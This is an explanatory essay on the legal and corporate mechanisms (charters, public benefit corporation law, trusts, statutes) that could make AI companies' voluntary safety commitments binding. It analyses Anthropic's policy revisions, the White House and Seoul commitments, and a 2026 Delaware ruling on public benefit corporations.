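# Legal and structural mechanisms that make voluntary AI company commitments binding

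## What it takes for a promise to bind a company

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) publicly promise to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, to guard the models against theft, to let outsiders inspect their work, or to run the business for the benefit of humanity. A *commitment* is a public statement, not required by law, that a company will or will not do something.

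Commitments take many forms. Anthropic keeps a web page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, though the motto had no legal force, as Ortutay notes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). In 2023, the White House gathered safety commitments from leading developers. On September 29, 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

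A commitment is legally binding when someone other than the company can enforce a duty to keep it, and the company cannot cancel that duty alone. If the obligation is only moral, the company judges its own conduct. Several legal devices might make a commitment binding: clauses in a corporate charter, trusts that elect directors, control by a nonprofit, "golden shares" that carry a veto, contracts, consumer protection law, securities law, and statutes that hold a company to its own published safety policy. Most of these are older than the AI industry, and some suit its promises better than others.

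### Four questions and a sample promise

Four questions help to compare the devices:

1. Is the duty definite enough that an outsider could tell when the company broke it?
2. Who is the *enforcer*, meaning the person or body with both the legal right and a reason to act?
3. What *remedy* can a court or agency order? It might award damages to someone the breach harmed, impose a fine, or issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop.
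4. Who can change or cancel the duty?

*Standing* is the legal right to bring a particular claim, but it achieves little if the person who has it has no motive to sue. For example, a stockholder may have the right to sue over a hasty product launch but prefer the profits from it.

Suppose that an AI company posts this invented promise on its website:

> We will not release a model more capable than any we have released before until an outside evaluator has tested it and found our stated safeguards in place.

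Real companies have come close to this. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, described talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that the company committed "voluntarily and unilaterally" to give evaluators access like an employee's, and that the evaluators have begun work. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company that signed the White House accord agreed to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls work as intended.

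As a bare website statement, the sample promise is fairly definite. Anyone could recognise the plainest breach, a new flagship model that goes on sale with no outside test. People could still dispute whether a preview for selected customers is a release, which measure decides that one model is more capable than another, and whether an evaluator paid by the company is "outside". But unlike many real promises, the sample links the test to the decision to release. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the 2023 White House commitments did not explain how the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) would affect deployment. The reported terms of the 2026 accord have a similar gap. A board committee receives the evaluator's reports and sees that the company fixes any problems, but those terms don't require the company to wait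 for the findings before releasing a model.

The sample promise fails on enforcement. A member of the public who reads the page has made no agreement with the company, and no statute makes an official responsible for checking that the test took place. With no one to enforce the promise, no court will have a case in which to order a remedy.

Whoever edits the company's website can also cancel the promise by deleting it. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew the pledge in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford uses the case to argue that companies can drop commitments whenever they like, with little immediate consequence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI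 governance arrangements, grades the voluntary commitments of leading laboratories as "failing" on accountability and notes that companies revise them unilaterally.

Even a bare promise can matter in court in one indirect way. In a negligence suit, judges often compare a company's conduct with that of similar companies. Wildeford notes that if outside testing became common practice, a developer's failure to do it could be used against it in court. But only someone who has already been harmed can bring such a claim, and they could bring it against a company that never promised anything. The court would be enforcing industry practice, which may not match what a particular company promised.

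### When breaking a promise pays

A simple condition shows what an enforcer and a remedy add. Breaking a promise pays when

gain > (chance of a sanction × size of the sanction) + loss of reputation.

In an example with invented numbers, the company can release its model three months early and earn an extra $300 million by skipping the outside test. There is a 10 percent chance that someone brings a successful case, and the fine would be $1 billion, so the expected fine is $100 million. Lost customers and recruits would cost another $50 million. The total expected loss is $150 million, so the breach is profitable. It stops being profitable once the chance of a fine reaches 25 percent, because the expected fine is then $250 million and the total expected loss is $300 million.

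For the bare website statement, the expected sanction is zero, so only the $50 million reputational loss offsets the gain. People disagree about how strong an incentive reputation is. Amodei thinks it is strong. He describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and writes that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. But he is describing his own company's strategy, and his example shows that good practices can spread, not that a company suffers much for breaking a promise. Wildeford also considers reputation a real incentive, but only while governments and the public are watching.

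Competition can increase what a company gains by breaking its promise. If a rival is about to launch, three months may be worth $600 million, and the chance of a sanction would then have to reach 55 percent to deter a breach. Wildeford describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma in which all the companies might be better off if all were careful, but each has reason to cut corners if it expects the others to. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a short race for supremacy in AI. Developers could act independently or enter binding agreements to act safely, with sanctions for those who broke their pledge. The agreements led to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario in the study, whether the sanctions came from peers or from an institution. Sanctioning all risk-taking, including by developers who had made no pledge, could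 produce bad outcomes. The model assumes that sanctions exist, but a real company's promise needs a legal source for them.

Whether a promise binds a company depends on more than the size of the fine. An injunction issued before the release prevents the company from gaining by breaking its promise, so it can deter even a company that could easily afford to pay. A right to cancel can make the penalty irrelevant, however large it is. If the company may lawfully withdraw its promise on Monday and release the model on Tuesday, it faces no sanction, only whatever embarrassment the withdrawal causes.

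### How a Delaware company makes decisions

In law, particular people decide on a company's behalf, although the condition treats the company as a single decision-maker. Several of the devices work by changing who those people are or what they owe to others. For American companies, the rules on these matters come mainly from the state of incorporation, very often Delaware. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, shows that it is a Delaware company.

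Stockholders elect the directors but do not run the business. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors manages the company or directs its management, unless that law or the company's charter provides otherwise. The board hires and fires the executives. Stockholders cannot order the board to hold back a product, but they can vote for other directors, and a majority can usually remove directors before their terms end.

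The *charter*, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the document that the founders file with the state to create the company. It sets the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the votes each class carries. Under section 102 of the Delaware Code, it may also limit the directors' powers, so long as the limit does not conflict with state law. A charter provision may depend on outside facts, including a decision by another person or body, if the charter clearly states how those facts affect the provision. On its face, the statute allows a clause that bars the board from approving a release until a named evaluator reports.

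Such a clause would be much harder to remove than a paragraph on a website. To amend a charter, the board must first adopt a resolution, and holders of a majority of the voting stock must then approve it. As Open Casebook explains, neither side can force an amendment on the other. The founders can require a larger majority to change the clause, and under section 242 of the Delaware Code, only that same larger majority can later remove the requirement. But a charter does not protect the clause if the board and a stockholder majority agree to remove it, and sometimes a single stockholder controls that majority.

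Each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and a charter can use share classes to separate voting power from financial rights almost completely. Anthropic's filing describes five classes of common stock. Class A shares, which are offered to the public, carry one vote each, and Class N shares generally carry none. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Holders of Class T shares elect and remove directors who make up a majority of the board. Classes E, F and T have no claim on profits. An amendment that would harm a class's special rights needs a separate vote of that class.

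Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe *fiduciary duties* of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, must also balance other interests. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company and not for personal advantage, and care means making informed decisions. According to *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's corporate law website, courts generally find a breach of the duty of care only where directors were grossly negligent. A company's charter may also free directors from paying damages for such a breach, though not for disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law.

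The *business judgment rule* gives directors further protection. If most directors have no conflicting interest, and they decide with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess the decision, even if it turns out badly. If the board of the sample company reads a memo on the risks, takes advice, and votes to release the model without the outside test, a stockholder who sues over the broken website promise will probably lose. A board that keeps the promise and loses $300 million has much the same protection, provided it believed in good faith that the delay served the company.

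Courts do not defer to directors' decisions that violate the law or the company's charter. *The Delaware Way* states explicitly that directors may not cause a company to break the law for profit, and that loyalty starts with keeping the company within its charter. So a board may weigh the business cost of breaking a promise on the company's website against the gain, but it may not treat a statute that way. Putting the promise in the charter would likewise make keeping it an obligation rather than a matter of judgment, though the people who could sue over it would still mainly be stockholders.

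### Duty, truthfulness and control

A duty to keep a promise is different from a duty not to lie about it and from a power to replace the people who break it, though public discussion often conflates the three. The release of an untested model illustrates the differences.

Suppose the company announces on the morning of the launch that it has dropped outside testing, and then releases the model. If it had a duty to keep its promise, it has broken that duty, but it has probably not deceived the people who buy the model that day, because it told them the truth. If it had skipped the test quietly and left the promise on its website, it could also be liable for deception. In either case, a trust or nonprofit with power over the board could replace directors, but the model would already be public, and the new directors would have no duty to keep the old promise unless some other device created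 one. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trust that elects directors of Anthropic cannot make the company's everyday decisions and, if it disagrees with the directors, has to go through the effort of removing them.

| | What matters after an untested release | Main devices |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to keep the promise | Whether the company released the model before the evaluator's finding | Contractual covenants, charter restrictions, statutes that require a company to follow its own safety framework |
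| Duty not to lie about it | Whether the company misled customers or investors | Consumer protection law, securities law |
| Control | Who can replace the directors or block the decision | Purpose trusts, nonprofit control, golden shares |

Some mechanisms don't fit neatly into one of these categories. A golden share gives its holder a veto over listed decisions. If the list covers releases, the holder can block one without replacing anyone, but may choose not to. When a nonprofit controls a company, the state attorney general can hold the nonprofit to its charitable purpose. A statute can require a company both to follow its safety framework and to describe it truthfully. A consent order, which is a settlement with a government agency, can resolve a case about a misleading statement by imposing specific duties for the future. The public benefit corporation fits least well, because its directors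 must weigh the public benefit against other interests, and they can do that conscientiously and still decide to release a model untested.

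## Safety policies that their authors can rewrite

Most AI safety promises are still like a statement on a company's website, which the company can rewrite on its own. Some are lists of commitments that several companies agreed with a government. Others are *safety frameworks*, in which one company publishes how it tests models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when a model reaches certain thresholds.

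### Promises to governments

The White House's July 2023 document *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists eight commitments made by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The companies promised to have staff and outside experts red-team new models, to share information about risks, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.) They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on major models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

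The introduction to the July document comes close to the sample promise. It describes a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", partly through external testing. The commitments themselves are weaker because they don't require a company to hold a model back, whatever the test results.

The July commitments on particular models apply only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", so a company that trailed its rivals could release its strongest model yet and they would not cover it. For the companies that joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* uses each company's own most advanced model as the baseline, as the sample promise does.

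In both versions, the companies "intend" the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This expiry clause is sensible because it would leave no gap between the commitments and the law, but the companies state only an intention to continue, without promising to do so. The clause also doesn't specify who decides whether a state law on one of the eight subjects, for example, is enough to end the commitments. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but the commitments were never formally ended.

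In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories were more international than those of the White House list and included Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China. Each company's central promise is to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below them. Unlike the White House list, the Seoul text ties the assessment of a model to the decision to release it, although each company sets its own thresholds.

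Many companies did publish frameworks, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 around the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford saw these releases as a sign that the industry was taking its commitments seriously.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough check on whether companies kept their commitments is a 2025 study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the White House text, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, they searched for evidence in documents the company itself had published by December 31, 2024. Two team members separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and the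 whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7 percent, and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 percent. The September group had only two months less to prepare, so the researchers suspect the commitments suited the first group's businesses better.

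Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none met all three indicators. The second-lowest average, 34.4 percent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, which also helps market them. On red-teaming, the subject of the sample promise, only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered all the risks on the White House list.

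These scores reflect public evidence of compliance, not compliance itself. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well but not disclose how, to avoid helping thieves. Other scores are probably too high. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92.2 percent, partly because companies that make no audio or image models received full marks. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct undermined them. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

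The study also does not show what the companies would have done without the White House commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models just as thoroughly. The evidence ends in late 2024, and several generations of models have been released since then.

I think the most telling figure for enforcement is that two scorers working from the same documents disagreed on almost a quarter of the items about whether a company had done what it promised. The researchers attribute much of this to vague wording. A court would face the same difficulty with a promise to "protect children" or "advance privacy", even if someone had the right to sue over it.

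### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

Safety frameworks can be more precise than the White House list, and Anthropic's has the best-documented history. The first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original rule, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

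The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions since then:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept the rule against training or deploying models without adequate safeguards. Lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, and loosened several testing requirements |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for help with weapons development. Dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below it |
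| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy and removed the unconditional pause |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Twice redefined the threshold for automated AI research. Gave the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors a say over outside reviews. Limited who must receive fully unredacted risk reports |

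Some of the early changes followed the company's lapses. In 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and said that the short interval between evaluations had led to rushed work, so it lengthened the interval. The change may well have improved the testing, but it also shows that a company that writes its own rules can extend a deadline after missing it.

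Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments". The company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement that Firstpost quotes. Version 3.4 was still current in December 2026.

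People disagree about whether this broke a promise. The person who led the rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the post concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as depending on other companies, and that the text read as unconditional. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some observers now give no weight to any laboratory's safety commitments.

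The revision followed the required procedure. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board must consult the trust before approving them, but it does not need the trust's consent. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it does not have to give advance notice.

The policy has some checks. Staff can report violations anonymously, and an outside firm reviews compliance with the main procedures about once a year. If the company justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks other developers already create, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. But the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what the policy means, and the policy gives no outsider a right to enforce it. Any such right must come from elsewhere, such as a statute requiring companies to follow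 their frameworks or a law against deceiving customers.

Version 3.4 also does not contain the sample promise. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only when a risk report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and has significant redactions, or when the trust asks for a review. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic does not have to wait for their comments before releasing a model.

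### Revisions at OpenAI and Google

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Readers at least know in advance what might lead OpenAI to relax the framework.

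Google's pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance had no such condition, and the company withdrew it in 2025. Wildeford points to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel from 2021, as a sign that Google was already returning to national security work while the pledge was in effect. If he is right, the pledge was a poor guide to the company's direction for about four years.

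### Restraint without a rule

Companies sometimes hold models back without being required to. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On November 30, nine months after removing its pause commitment, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

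These cases suggest that a company may withhold a model even when the expected legal sanction for releasing it is zero. Reputation, fear of an accident, or the beliefs of the people in charge can outweigh the revenue. Anthropic had said in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it then paused.

However, both companies applied their own standards, and either can change its mind without anyone's permission. Outsiders also hear more about models that companies hold back than about those released after a close internal argument, so the two cases show that voluntary restraint happens but not how often it fails.

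### Should commitments be hard to revise?

The case for making commitments hard to revise runs roughly as follows:

1. A promise of restraint matters most when the company would rather not keep it.
2. At that point, the people who can revise the promise are under the greatest pressure to do so, from investors, customers and competitors.
3. Other people have already acted on the promise. Employees have joined the company, for example, and governments may have put off legislation.
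4. If the company can revise the promise freely, it fails when it is most needed, and the people who relied on it bear some of the cost.

Anthropic's policy history partly supports the point about pressure, since the company cited competition when it dropped the pause. But it did not do so during a crisis. Anthropic writes that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while less careful developers carried on, "has not yet arisen". A defender could call this an honest and timely correction, while a critic could answer that Anthropic removed the rule before it was first seriously tested.

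There is also some evidence of reliance. By Amodei's account, some recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices. It is less clear how far they were entitled to rely on the pause, because the company had always reserved the right to revise its policy. Reliance is also a better argument for advance notice of changes than for a permanent policy. With three months' notice, an employee can object or leave, and a legislature can reconsider whether to act.

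One argument for keeping commitments easy to revise is that early rules are often wrong. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin between a model's tested abilities and the danger threshold, equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, but the company later found it could not measure this margin confidently. It has also had to redefine its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026. A rule that nobody can apply wastes effort and may give false comfort, so someone has to be able to fix it.

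This is convincing for test methods and technical thresholds, but less so for the pause itself. A company that discovers a measurement doesn't work has a reason to replace it, but has learned little about whether to stop when it lacks adequate safeguards.

The other strand concerns rivals, and it was the main reason Anthropic gave for version 3.0. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence the industry. Stopping could therefore make the world less safe.

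Whether it would depends on several things that are hard to know. The rivals must be close behind and substantially less careful, the company's influence must depend on staying near the front, and its pause must not lead others to slow down, whether by example or by prompting governments to act. Every developer that thinks itself more responsible than its competitors, which probably includes most of them, can also make this argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause.

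Much of this disagreement is about who should be able to revise a commitment, and how quickly. A binding commitment need not be permanent. For instance, the company could keep the power to correct technical errors but need an outside body's consent to remove a pause or a required test. This would address the objection about early mistakes fairly well, but would address the one about rivals only if the outside body could judge the state of competition and act in time.

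### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional commitment tries to deal with rivals in advance, by stating when the company will hold back and when it won't. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains two conditional promises to delay development and deployment. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
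- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

These promises avoid the worst outcome for a careful company, in which it stops alone and a reckless rival overtakes it. Making them is also more candid than making an unconditional pledge that the company expects to abandon under pressure. But neither promise applies when a close competitor has weak safeguards, and one careless competitor is enough to release every company from the second. This leaves a large gap, because people most want companies to be careful in that kind of race.

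The two policies also place the burden of proof differently. Anthropic promises to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell. When in doubt, it has no duty to wait. OpenAI's requirements stay in place until a rival's release gives it a reason to relax them, so its clause is stricter under the same uncertainty.

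The effect of a safety policy depends heavily on how the company interprets it, as events in November 2026 showed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a securities filing in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead also depends on whether a highly capable model is imminent and whether any competitor is close, and Anthropic judges both itself.

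Conditional promises can also fail to constrain the companies that make them. Suppose two companies each promise to wait for an outside test if the other does. They keep their promises if both wait, but also if neither does. To move from neither waiting to both waiting, each company needs a reliable way to see what the other is doing and some reason to believe that the other will not soon change its terms.

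The sample company could write a better conditional promise than this. It could promise to wait for the outside test unless an independent panel confirmed that a rival had already released a comparable model without one, and to give 90 days' notice of any change to the policy. The panel would settle disputed facts, the exception would let the company respond to reckless rivals, and the notice period would protect people who had relied on the promise. But if these terms appeared only on the company's website, the company could delete them, including the notice period, without warning.

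## Public benefit corporation charters

A company can put its purpose in its charter, which is harder to change than a web page. AI companies usually do this by becoming a *public benefit corporation* (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Delaware created the form in 2013. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is the company that runs OpenAI's business under a nonprofit's control. A 2026 Irish Times article, *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, described Anthropic as set to become the most valuable PBC.

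A PBC is a for-profit company. Its stockholders can collect dividends and sell their shares at a profit, and it pays tax like other companies. A nonprofit has no owners to pay, and a state attorney general supervises what it does with its assets.

PBC status is also different from B Corp certification, which B Lab, a private nonprofit, grants to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. A company does not need this certification to be a PBC, and losing it does not change the legal duties of a PBC's directors.

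### What the Delaware statute requires

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a public benefit corporation's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. This can be almost any good effect, or reduction of a bad one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders.

The public benefit named in a charter can be very broad. Anthropic's is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Two directors could disagree about whether to release a model and both cite that wording in support.

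The main duty, in section 365, requires the board to run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The statute sets no weights or order of priority. If the sample company could earn $300 million by skipping its outside test, its directors would have to decide for themselves how to weigh that money against a risk to the public.

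Under Section 365, directors also owe no duty to a person just because that person would gain from the public benefit or suffers from the company's conduct. Someone who fears an untested model, or has been harmed by it, therefore cannot sue the directors for striking the wrong balance.

Directors owe the duty to the company and its stockholders, but a *safe harbour* treats them as having met it if their decision was informed, disinterested, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in a PBC does not by itself make a director interested, so directors whose shares would gain from an early launch can usually rely on the safe harbour.

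Under Section 367, stockholders can sue over the balance only if they together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need either 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At a valuation of $500 billion, stockholders of a private PBC would need $10 billion of stock between them, while those of a listed PBC would need only $2 million. A stock market listing therefore makes it much easier to find someone with standing to defend the company's mission.

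Finally, section 366 requires a report to stockholders at least once every two years. It must include:

- the board's objectives for promoting the benefit and the interests of those affected
- the standards the board uses to measure progress
- facts about the company's success, based on those standards
- an assessment of that success

The board chooses the objectives and standards, and the company assesses its own performance against them. The charter or bylaws may require annual reports, publication or an outside certifier, but the statute does not. If the sample company made "no release without an outside test" one of its objectives, it would have to give stockholders facts about its record on that objective, which might help someone prepare a lawsuit. But the board could choose a different objective for the next report.

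### The duty to get the best price

For 13 years, no court explained how these rules worked. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that there was no direct case law on PBCs until July 2026. The first ruling came in a dispute over a change of control, where the law for ordinary companies most limits directors' freedom to consider anything but money.

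*Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision about the takeover of the cosmetics company, requires the board of an ordinary corporation to seek the best price reasonably available for the stockholders once it decides to sell control. The board may not accept a lower bid on the grounds that the bidder would treat employees or the public better.

Judges also review these sales more closely than other decisions, because even honest directors may have mixed motives when the company is for sale. They may want to keep their jobs, for instance, or favour a bidder they like. A court therefore generally applies *enhanced scrutiny* instead of deferring to the board under the business judgment rule. It asks whether the directors' goal was reasonable and whether they pursued it in a reasonable way.

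Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter. Elon Musk's 2022 offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that, in Gadinis's view, refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to control a public forum. Gadinis says the public benefit charter is meant to avoid this situation.

An AI company could face the same problem if the highest bidder had a poor safety record. Some lawyers have called PBC status a "sweet pill", a play on the "poison pill" that companies use to fend off takeovers. The idea, as Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains, is that directors may, or even must, reject a higher offer from a buyer who won't support the company's mission.

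### The MPower financing

Vice Chancellor Cook was the first judge to test that idea, in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026). The case was about MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC that has lent more than $600 million to international students to study in the United States. Because the defendants asked him to dismiss the case before trial, Cook assumed that the stockholders' allegations were true.

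In January 2025, MPower was short of cash. Its debt agreements required it to hold $17 million by the end of the month. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its common stock. One day before the deadline, they offered $20 million in new financing if they could also convert the old debt into stock. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with a valuation of $15.50 a share in a 2021 financing round.

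At a conversion price of $2.25, $109 million of debt becomes about 48 million shares, rather than the roughly 7 million it would have become at $15.50. That would give the funds nearly 85 percent of the company and reduce the other stockholders' portion from 74.5 percent to about 15 percent.

MPower's board appointed a special committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and told the adviser to look for an offer that would dilute the other stockholders less. The company's outside lawyer and its chief executive both recommended a stockholder vote, but a director chosen by Tilden Park objected. Holders of more than half the stock then wrote to oppose the deal and ask for a vote. The committee approved the deal on March 28 without a stockholder vote. The funds also gained the right to appoint seven directors, and MPower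 now needed their consent to issue stock, merge, or hire and fire managers.

Eleven current and former stockholders, who together held nearly 30 percent of the common stock, sued that August. They claimed that the committee had breached its fiduciary duty and that the funds had aided the breach. This first court test of the PBC statute was about money. The stockholders mainly complained that the adviser had not searched hard enough for a better deal, and they did not argue that the financing was bad for international students.

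### What the court decided

Cook dismissed the case on July 29, 2026, and barred the stockholders from refiling it. He held that PBC directors have no duty to get the highest price when they sell control, because a duty to pursue price alone would contradict their statutory duty to balance. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that often advises boards on takeovers, wrote that under this rule PBC directors "can and must balance".

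This confirms half of the sweet pill theory, that the board of a PBC may choose a lower bid from a more careful buyer. Cook did not hold that the board must do so, and MPower's directors had not turned anyone away to protect the mission.

The stockholders lost because of the safe harbour. They had the burden of stating facts that, if true, would show that the committee fell outside it, and Cook went through each requirement:

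- **Disinterested.** The stockholders conceded that the three directors had no conflict.
- **Informed.** They also conceded that they could not show gross negligence, which would be necessary under the business judgment rule. Cook found that they would fail under enhanced scrutiny too. They had criticised only the search for a better price, which concerns one of the three interests that PBC directors must balance.
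- **Not beyond sound judgment.** Cook treated this as the test for *waste*, a deal in which the company gets essentially nothing for what it gives. MPower got money it badly needed.

The stockholders argued that the record did not show the committee had balanced anything. Cook rejected this because they had not made the claim in their complaint and had no facts to support it. They had not used their legal right to inspect the company's books and records before suing. Whoever sues a PBC's board must therefore first find evidence that it failed to balance the three interests, and the board does not have to begin by proving that it did.

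The claim against the funds also failed, because the PBC safe harbour treats directors as having met their duties, so there is no breach for anyone to assist. When a charter only shields directors from damages for carelessness, the breach remains, and a court can still hold an outsider liable for assisting it. Under the safe harbour, an investor who pressed a PBC's board to skip a safety test would likewise avoid that liability whenever the directors were protected.

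However, PBC status probably did not change who won. Cook wrote that he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim against the directors on two other grounds that ordinary companies can also use: a newer safe harbour for deals that independent directors approve in good faith, and the clause in MPower's charter that limits directors' liability.

The ruling left several questions open. Cook suggested that judges might apply a form of enhanced scrutiny to sales of PBCs, asking whether the directors' balance was reasonable, but he did not decide whether they should. He also did not decide whether directors' decisions in such a sale count as "informed" as long as the directors were not grossly negligent. Because the complaint did not mention balancing, he did not explain what a board has to do to balance properly.

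Another uncertainty, more important for AI safety, is whether directors lose the safe harbour if they ignore only one of the three interests they must balance. According to Cook, a plaintiff must state facts suggesting that the directors failed to inform themselves about "the three interests". Read literally, this would protect a board that studied its revenue forecasts carefully but never looked at safety, since it would have informed itself about one of the three. That would make the balancing duty almost meaningless. A later judge could instead hold that ignoring any one interest is enough to lose the protection. The court did not have to choose between these readings because the MPower stockholders alleged nothing about two of the interests. The Delaware Supreme Court could also disagree with this trial court decision.

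### The sample promise in a PBC

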